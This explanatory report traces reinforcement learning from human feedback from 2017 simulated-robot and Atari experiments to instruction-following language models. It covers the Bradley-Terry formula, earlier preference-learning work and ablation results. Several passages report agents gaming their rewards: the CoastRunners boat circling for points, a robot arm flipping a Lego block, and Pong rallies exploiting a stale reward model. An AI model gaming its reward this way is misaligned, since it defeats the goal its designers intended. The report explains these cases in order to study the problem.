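# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from simulated robots to language models that follow instructions

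## What is learning from human comparisons, and why was it wanted?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI system for a task whose goal is hard to write as a formula. People compare two outputs and choose the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict those choices by giving each output a score, and a second network then learns to produce outputs that score well. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI, an American AI company, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used the method to train simulated robots and video game players. OpenAI later applied it to language models and used it as part of ChatGPT's training.

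One of the 2017 tasks was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot that consists of a single jointed leg. Anyone who watches two clips of it can tell which looks more like a backflip, but it is harder to express that judgement as a formula based on positions and velocities. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, includes a formula that took two hours to write. It multiplies the speed of backward roll by one plus small bonuses for height, for the work the joints do and for backward motion. The robot trained with this formula learned to flip, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from about 900 human comparisons. Because the developers were judging their own method on a single task, the example illustrates why they wanted the method better than it proves the method's worth.

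### Reinforcement learning and the reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the system receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action, and the surroundings return a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. A trajectory is the whole run of observations and actions from start to finish. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward over its trajectories:

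$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The observation is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random and the temperature fluctuates. Over many attempts, turning the heater on in a cold room earns more reward than leaving it off, so the policy becomes more likely to turn it on when the room is cold.

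The shifting is the job of the training algorithm, and the work in this report mostly relies on a family called policy-gradient methods. The policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first factor, $\Psi_t$, measures how well things went, often relative to the average. The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. If things went better than average, the update makes the action more likely the next time the situation arises; if they went worse, it makes the action less likely. No one supplies the correct action. The algorithm receives information about the goal only through the reward, so if the reward is wrong, the algorithm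 learns to pursue the wrong goal.

### When the reward and the goal come apart

The thermostat's reward measures exactly what the designer wants. In most tasks, the designer settles for rewarding something measurable that usually goes along with success.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough to serve as the reward. The trained policy instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored about 20 per cent more than human players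 on average.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) later gave this kind of behaviour a general name and defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down instead.

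A designer can fix a faulty reward formula by adding conditions, but the conditions needed are easy to miss until something has gone wrong. For the Lego task, the designer could also require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the two blocks line up. Krakovna and colleagues add that better algorithms make the problem worse, because a strong optimiser can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would never reach. For some tasks, it is hard to write even a first version of the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the backflip, gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings.

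### Why not show the system, or score it by hand?

A designer who cannot write the goal down might demonstrate it instead. The system can copy the demonstrations directly (imitation learning), or an algorithm can infer the reward the demonstrator seemed to be pursuing (inverse reinforcement learning) and train the system on that reward. This would probably work for CoastRunners, since people can steer the boat and nearly all of them would try to finish the race. Demonstration fails when the person cannot perform the task. Hopper's body is unlike a person's, and a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape is very hard to operate by hand, even if a spectator can easily tell whether it is doing well.

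Another option is to keep reinforcement learning and have a person supply the reward by watching the system and scoring what it does, but this takes too much of the person's time. Christiano and colleagues ran their Atari training for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at about 15 steps per second. One person watching at normal speed would need about 23 forty-hour weeks for a single run of one game, and would have to score consistently throughout. The researchers judged that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before it could be used to train such systems.

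### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In their solution, a person judges a small sample of the behaviour, and a reward model is fitted to those judgements. The reward model then scores everything else, including behaviour that no person ever sees, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the policy. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put the share that a person had to review at around 0.1 per cent; the paper gives a more cautious figure of under 1 per cent.

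The judgements were comparisons because Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare two clips consistently far more easily than they could score them consistently. It is hard to say whether a stumbling robot deserves a 3 or a 4, and harder to apply the same standard an hour later. But a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so the method works only if the reward model generalises well from a few hundred or a few thousand choices.

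Learning from comparisons also leaves part of the older problem unsolved. A learned reward is still a stand-in for what people want, and a policy can exploit its errors just as the boat exploited the game's score. Krakovna and colleagues make this point, and note that people can correct the exploit with further feedback, though this works only if someone notices it.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If two items have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

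$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way. The gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. In the 2017 experiments, the items compared were clips of one to two seconds. The reward model gave each step a number, and a clip's score was the sum of those numbers. This let the model spread the credit for one judgement over individual steps, which gave the reinforcement learning algorithm the step-by-step reward it needs.

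Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted probabilities agree with the choices people made. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. For a single comparison it is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

where $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose the first item, and the reverse if they chose the second. In the 2017 paper a tie counted as one half each.

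Suppose the reward model gives the first clip 2.0 and the second 1.0. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. If the person chose the first, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If they chose the second, it is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip the person did not choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the unexpected choice here moves the scores nearly three times as far as the expected one.

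The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 give the same 0.73 and the same loss, because adding a constant to both multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, however many there are, and a score of 2.0 on its own does not mean that a clip is good. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

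The size of a gap shows how consistently people prefer one item to another, not how much better they think it is. A gap of 1.0 means that people would pick the first item about 73 per cent of the time. If everybody always picks one summary over another because of a single misplaced comma, the best-fitting gap is very large, although nobody cares much about the comma.

The formula makes two further assumptions that don't hold for real judges. The first is that mistakes become extremely rare as the gap grows. At a gap of 10, the formula gives the worse item less than one chance in 20,000 of being chosen, but real people sometimes press the wrong key whatever the clips contain. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. The second assumption is that a single scale of quality lies behind all the choices. If six labellers in ten firmly prefer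 one answer and four firmly prefer the other, the fitted gap is about 0.41, the same as if all ten were unsure and each had a 60 per cent chance of choosing the first answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) count such differences between people among the method's basic statistical problems.

### Simulated robots, Atari games and language models

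The 2017 paper tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, both already standard settings in reinforcement learning. The robots, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, are jointed bodies, some with one leg and some with several. The policy receives their positions and velocities and sets the forces at the joints. The Atari benchmark, or Arcade Learning Environment, lets a program play old Atari console games. Normally, the policy receives the screen image and picks controller moves, and its reward comes from the game's score.

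Both settings come with a reward already written, although the method is meant for tasks that lack one. The researchers could therefore hide the reward during training, let the system learn from comparisons alone, and afterwards use the reward to measure how well it had done. The backflip had no written reward, so they could judge it only by watching.

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

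$$p(s) = \prod_{t} p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

A language model writes by picking a token from its predictions, adding it to the text and repeating. The result is a likely continuation of the text, but it may not be a useful answer. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with RLHF and other further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. The difference reflects all of that further training, so it doesn't show how much RLHF contributed.

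Reinforcement learning can be applied to a language model with little change. The prompt is the observation, the response is the action, and the model is the policy. The reward model is commonly a pretrained language model too, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number for the whole response. Unlike a robot's policy, which starts from random movements, a language model starts with considerable ability that careless training could damage. The usual method therefore also reduces the reward when the model drifts from the starting model (the KL penalty).

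The reason for wanting comparisons also applies to language models. There is no formula for a good summary or a polite refusal. People do write examples for the model to imitate, but Liu and colleagues point out that good examples are expensive, and that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

Four papers took the method from robots to instruction-following language models:

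- **2017:** *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, on simulated robots and Atari games.
- **2019:** *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, on the style of short texts and on summaries.
- **2020:** *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles.
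- **2022:** *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, on turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

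## What had been tried before 2017?

By 2017, researchers had been training software on people's judgements for about a decade. In some systems, a person rated the behaviour as it happened. In others, the person chose the better of two behaviours, and a program fitted a score to those choices and searched for behaviour that scored well. The 2017 method has the same core. The earlier tasks were small, however, and some experiments used a second program in place of the person.

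### Rating behaviour as it happens

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed a framework of that name, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A trainer watches the system on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A linear model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ predicts the feedback that the trainer would give to action $a$ in situation $s$. Each key press corrects the model in proportion to its error, and the system then takes the action with the highest prediction:

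$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

This is close to a reward model, but the system doesn't add up predicted feedback over the future, as a reinforcement learning algorithm would. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. The trainer therefore has to be able to judge individual moves as well as recognize a good result.

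*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) tested its framework on two tasks. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and nineteen trained programs to drive in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock between two hills until it is fast enough to climb out. On each task, at least a quarter of the trainers could not program. In Tetris, they could judge every placement of a piece. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions, so the program spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

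After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers had their systems clearing an average of about 66 lines by the third game. An earlier program that learned from the game's own score had needed about 120 games to reach 50. Slower methods eventually cleared far more lines, and one genetic algorithm reached more than 586,000 after 3,000 games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the system play any better.

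Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011), in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, fed a person's rewards directly to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without a model of the trainer. They wanted amputees to be able to adjust a powered artificial arm controlled by the electrical activity of muscles. In the experiment, muscle signals recorded from one able-bodied person drove the elbow and wrist of a simulated arm. A user saw the target posture laid over the arm's actual posture and could press a key to give a reward of 0.5 or −0.5; otherwise the reward was zero. After less than ten minutes of the user's time, the arm kept to the target angles for most of the evaluation, including on a second recording not used in training.

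Without a model of the user's judgement, the arm can learn only while the user is there to judge. The same need for a person to be present throughout ruled out scoring Atari games by hand. TAMER's fitted model can keep choosing actions after the trainer leaves, but Christiano and colleagues noted that it had worked only in much simpler settings, where the system could learn the desired policy fairly quickly.

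Live ratings may also drift over time. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the system improves, so a move that earns approval early on earns none later. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later method, COACH, that accounts for this by treating feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the system's current policy.

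### Ranking whole demonstrations

Comparisons should suffer less from this drift. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) turned to them in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* because of a problem in swarm robotics. Someone who wants a swarm to behave in a certain way usually can't say what each robot should do, so they can't write a reward for each robot or demonstrate its behavior. They may still be able to tell which of two attempts came closer to what they wanted.

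In their method the robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program then fits a score to the rankings, searches for a policy that does well on the score, and has the robot demonstrate that one. To turn a demonstration into numbers, the program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar moments and records the share of time $u_i$ that the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum:

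$$J(u) = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

If a robot spends 70 per cent of a run in a cluster with weight 2 and 30 per cent in a cluster with weight −1, the run scores 1.1. The fitting procedure chooses small weights that put each preferred run at least 1 point above the run it beat, with a penalty for any shortfall. Each weight is in effect a value for one kind of moment, so the program turns judgements of whole runs into something like a step-by-step reward.

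In one experiment, a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors had to cross a maze. With the fitted score, it reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings directly. In another, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the fitted score cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten. In both experiments, a rule ranked the runs instead of a person. In the maze, it ranked a run higher if the robot ended nearer the goal or got there sooner. In the arena, it ranked a run higher if the two robots explored more of the area together. The speed-ups show that the fitted score makes good use of consistent answers, but people's answers may not be consistent.

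Every ranking costs the expert some effort, so it matters which run the robot shows next. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, chose it by considering all the weightings that agree with the rankings so far. Some of these put a candidate run $x$ above the best run yet seen, $x^*$, and others put it below. The criterion on which they built adds up the expected value of whichever run would win:

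$$\mathrm{EUS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x > x^*}\big[\langle w, x\rangle\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x < x^*}\big[\langle w, x^*\rangle\big]$$

A candidate scores well if it has a real chance of beating the current best by a good margin. Calculating this score exactly was impractical for robot policies, so *APRIL* used an approximation. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment problem.

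In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, from the same group, had a human expert state preferences between behaviours, and tested the approach in simulation and on the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), allowed for the user's limited competence as a judge. The 2017 paper's assumption that one answer in ten is random serves a similar purpose.

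A German group used the word "preference" differently. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) ranked the actions available in a given situation, and Fürnkranz and colleagues continued this work in 2012. The program tries each action, follows the current policy to the end and compares the outcomes. It then learns a ranking of actions for each situation, with no reward function in between. Wilson and colleagues at Oregon State University pointed out that the method never consults an expert and needs to know the reward already. The work showed that a program can learn a policy from orderings alone, but it left open where the orderings come from when nobody can write down the reward.

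### Comparing short clips

Akrour and colleagues remarked at the end of their 2011 paper that an expert might like or dislike only a fragment of a run. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, based their method on comparing fragments. The expert sees two short runs that begin in the same state and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. These runs lasted 10 or 20 steps on three of the four tasks, and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, on the fourth, which was balancing a bicycle.

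They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run is closer to what that policy would have done. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the expected distances of the two runs from the target's behaviour, then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the expert's answers are. The curve turns distances into preference probabilities, as the Bradley-Terry formula does with scores. A run that reaches the goal by a route the target policy would never take counts as bad, so the system can learn to resemble the target, but nothing in the method favors improving on it. Once it has enough answers, the program picks the most probable target policy and uses it, without any reinforcement learning.

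The method learned the target policy on all four tasks, and choosing its questions helped a good deal on some of them. In Mountain Car, 50 chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs of policies tended to behave almost identically and the answers carried little information. Choosing the questions made little difference with the bicycle or with a two-link robot swinging itself into a handstand. The expert was again a program, with a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand, and it answered using the distance formula that the learner assumed. This made the test favourable, since a real judge has no reason to follow that formula.

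| Work | Task | Feedback | What the program fitted | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | Tetris, Mountain Car | Approve or disapprove, live | Linear model of the trainer's feedback | 28 trainings by people |
| Pilarski and colleagues, 2011 | Simulated elbow and wrist | Approve or disapprove, live | No reward model | A person |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Maze, two-robot exploration | Ranking of whole runs | Linear score on clustered sensor readings | A rule |
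| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Four small control tasks | Choice between short runs | Hidden target policy | A program |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots, Atari | Choice between short clips | Neural network reward | Paid non-experts |

### Rewards for text

Language researchers had meanwhile begun to use reinforcement learning with the automatic scores they already had for judging a system's output. BLEU, used for translation, counts the short word sequences that the output shares with a human translation, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. A model trained to predict the next word is not trained to do well on either score, so Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used such scores as the reward in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

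When the reward is word overlap with a reference text, no one has to judge the outputs during training, but every training example needs a reference, and a good paraphrase that shares few words with it earns little. Like the score in CoastRunners, word overlap tracks success only up to a point. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found that a summariser trained on ROUGE alone could get a higher ROUGE score than one trained on a mixture of ROUGE and next-word prediction, yet produce summaries that human judges found less readable.

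For machine translation, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected both five-point ratings and pairwise comparisons from people. The two kinds of feedback were about equally consistent, but a reward model learned more easily from the ratings. Training on a reward fitted to ratings of 800 translations raised the system's BLEU score by more than one point. Although this work came a year after the robot experiments, it is evidence against treating comparisons as the better form of feedback everywhere. Christiano and colleagues had claimed only that comparisons were easier for people in some domains.

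### Origin or scaling result?

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which let them teach far more complicated behaviour than anyone had before.

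According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the reward could be a linear function of hand-coded features. The 2017 paper's own robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and its Atari policies had no hand-built features. "Hand-coded" is not quite right for the method in *APRIL*, whose clusters come from the robot's own readings and need no knowledge of the task. But the 2011 paper acknowledges that the number of clusters grows exponentially as the readings become more varied or the clusters finer. That makes them a poor basis for learning from the screen of a video game, and a neural network that learns its own features avoids the problem.

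Akrour's expert judged whole runs, while Christiano and colleagues showed their judges only short clips. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. This mattered because training a neural network takes many more comparisons than fitting a short list of weights. Wilson had the idea of using short clips, but that version needed a simulator that could start both clips from the same chosen state. The 2017 method removed that requirement by letting people compare clips that began in different states.

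Later histories start in different places. Yang's Stanford lecture slides, *Learning from Human Feedback*, begin with TAMER in 2008 and go straight to the 2017 paper. A survey by Zhang and colleagues presents the 2017 work as an extension of earlier preference methods to deep reinforcement learning, though Peter Stone, one of its co-authors, helped create TAMER. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) goes much further back, to the economics of utility and the theory of optimal control. The chapter *A Tiny History of RLHF* in Lambert's textbook calls its first period "Origins to 2018". It deliberately concentrates on recent work that led to ChatGPT and refers readers to surveys for the rest.

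If RLHF means fitting a score to judgements of behaviour and then searching for behaviour that scores well, it is hard to argue that it began in 2017. Akrour and colleagues were already doing this in 2011, although a rule made the judgements and they used evolutionary search where the later work used reinforcement learning. None of these earlier systems combined a neural network reward, short clips, judges with no expertise and a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 paper, describes its contribution as scaling. That fits the evidence better, provided that scaling includes replacing the linear score and the ranking of whole runs, neither of which would have worked for Atari.

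## How did the 2017 experiments work, and what did they show?

A person needs three to five seconds to compare two short clips, and a simulator can produce a great deal of new behaviour in that time. Christiano and colleagues therefore let training carry on while the person judged. Their method consists of three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator or game, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
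2. A program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the first process uses the updated version.

Each process affects the others. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no earlier clip showed, so the reward model needs new comparisons. Updating the reward model then slightly changes the policy's goal. Many reinforcement learning algorithms work poorly when the goal changes, so the researchers chose policy-gradient methods. For the robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect, and actions count as good or bad relative to that estimate.

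They kept the standard settings for both algorithms, except that they adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. A policy that has settled into one way of acting explores too little to respond to changes in the reward.

### From an answer to a reward

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, for Atari. The judge could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie trained the reward model to give the two clips similar scores. The researchers dropped pairs marked "can't tell", because that answer gave no information about the scores.

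The Bradley-Terry formula works on the sum over the clip, so a good event counts the same whether it comes at the beginning of the clip or the end. For sums of 2.0 and 1.0, it gives the first clip a 0.73 chance of winning. With the 10 per cent allowance for random answers, in which case each clip wins half the time, this becomes

$$P' = 0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71$$

The correction has a large effect only when the pair is lopsided. If the judge picks the worse clip by mistake at a gap of 10, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, and training changes the reward model a good deal to fit that mistake. With the correction, the predicted chance that the judge picks the worse clip never falls below 0.05, so the loss never rises above about 3.

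The researchers trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They held back some data to check that each model was not just memorising the answers. They put the three models' outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the reward for the policy.

The researchers also used the three models to choose questions. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the judge those on which the three predictions differed most. Suppose the models give the left clip a 90, a 50 and a 20 per cent chance of winning. They can't all be right, so an answer should be informative. If all three give it 50 per cent, the program skips the pair, even though each model is as unsure as it could be. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation. Ideally, they would have estimated how useful each answer would be, as Akrour's group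 had tried to do in *APRIL*.

A quarter of the robot comparisons, and 500 of the Atari ones, were made before the policy had learned anything and showed it moving at random. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, to half its initial level after 2 million frames for the robots and 5 million for Atari. The early labels kept the policy from training on a worthless reward at the start, and the later ones updated the reward model to cover what the policy had since learned to do.

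### Keeping the goal out of the environment

The researchers wanted the comparisons to be the only source of information about the goal, but standard test environments reveal part of it. In the usual version of several robot tasks, the run stops when the robot falls over. If continuing the run brings positive reward, the policy may learn to stay upright even if no judge has ever marked a fall as bad. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden true reward, which the policy had to learn about from the comparisons. In Atari, they removed the signals that a life had been lost or the game had ended, so the policy was trained on what appeared to be one continuous game.

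The Atari screen shows the score, which a network could learn to read, so the researchers covered it with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. For the robots, they removed the penalty for large joint forces from the true reward, since people watching a clip can't see those forces.

### Robots

There were eight robot tasks. Four asked a jointed body to travel to the right (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer and Cheetah), and a fifth, Ant, also rewarded staying upright. In Reacher an arm had to touch a target, and the last two tasks involved balancing a single or a double pendulum. Christiano and colleagues compared three kinds of training on each task:

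- ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward;
- learning from 700 human comparisons;
- learning from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with more true reward.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, though progress was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. At three to five seconds each, 700 labels take a person between 35 minutes and an hour.

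Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm but were told how to compare the clips. For Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to break near-ties by how high the centre was. These instructions are close to a verbal statement of the reward formula. The robot tasks are therefore good evidence that a reward model can learn a clear goal from comparisons, but weaker evidence that it can learn a goal nobody can describe in a sentence or two.

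Surprisingly, training on 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than training on the true reward. Each label recorded only which of two clips had more true reward, so the labels carried less information than the reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. One of the three reviewers of their paper for the 2017 NIPS conference found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The published conference version does not contain one, although it adds that the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus might be responsible. The first explanation is possible, because less information need not mean slower learning, but the experiments didn't separate it from the other two.

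On the Ant task, human labels clearly worked better than synthetic ones. The researchers' first instruction to the contractors was to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped it learn to walk. The written reward already had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. So the advantage of human labels came at least partly from the researchers' instruction.

### Atari

The Atari experiments used 5,500 human comparisons per game. Contractors played each game for five minutes before judging clips from it, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about. The clips in 5,500 pairs contain 275,000 steps in total, about 0.55 per cent of the 50 million in a run. This is consistent with the paper's "less than 1%" but higher than the 0.1 per cent given by both DeepMind and the conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues.

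The method had more trouble with Atari games. With synthetic labels, it came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. It also came close on Seaquest and Q\*bert, but learned more slowly. It never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Space Invaders or Breakout, though the policy often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

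On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the shortfall: mistakes by the judges, different standards among contractors on the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate many labels in one short stretch of training.

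The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level of Q\*bert, a game where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The researchers thought short clips of the game might be confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in their announcement that the system had "failed to work at all" on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout".

In Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars, the policy trained on human feedback did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. It did about as well as DQN, an earlier DeepMind algorithm for Atari games. A policy that starts with random moves hardly ever overtakes anything, so it can learn almost nothing from the game's score. The human judges tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, which gave the policy a reward long before it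 managed to overtake.

### Goals without a written reward

Three further experiments tested the method on goals with no existing reward. In the first, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The 900 comparisons took under an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI, the policy built up about 70 hours of simulated experience in that period. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, the policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It did this for much of each game, although changes in the background confused it.

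These experiments are the closest to the method's purpose, but they have the weakest measurements. The evidence is a set of videos, and the researchers did the judging themselves. They knew the algorithm and had a clear idea of what they wanted, so other people may need more than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also estimated the cost of an Atari run. Renting a machine with one graphics processor for about a day cost about $25. Providing 5,000 labels took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit, because computing already cost nearly as much as labeling.

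The cost of one successful run doesn't include the debugging and failed runs that come before it. Matthew Rahtz spent eight months and about $850 reproducing the method as a side project, as he recounts in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Most of his working time went into debugging. For a couple of months, his training runs failed because of an error in how he scaled the rewards and images, even though the reward model seemed to predict comparisons accurately. Accurate predictions therefore didn't guarantee that a policy could learn from the reward.

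### Which parts of the design mattered?

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time and retrained the system, using synthetic labels instead of human ones. They averaged results over five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game.

In the most revealing variation, the researchers collected all the labels at the start. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and the policy pursued that part. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies went on endlessly. The labels all came from a beginner's play, which presumably included many lost points and few long rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that once feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate the reward for situations not covered by earlier feedback. If its estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out. If labeling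 had continued, a judge would have seen the long rallies and could have marked them down. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy is learning.

Clips also worked better than single frames. On the robot tasks, the only ones where the researchers tried single frames, matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People needed a while to understand what a very short clip showed, so shortening it saved them hardly any time. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was true.

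They also tried training the reward model on each clip's actual total reward instead of on comparisons between clips. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that exact totals are hard to predict. On Atari, they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, which removed that difficulty, and neither kind of label was consistently better. A program supplied the scores, so this test doesn't show whether people can score clips consistently.

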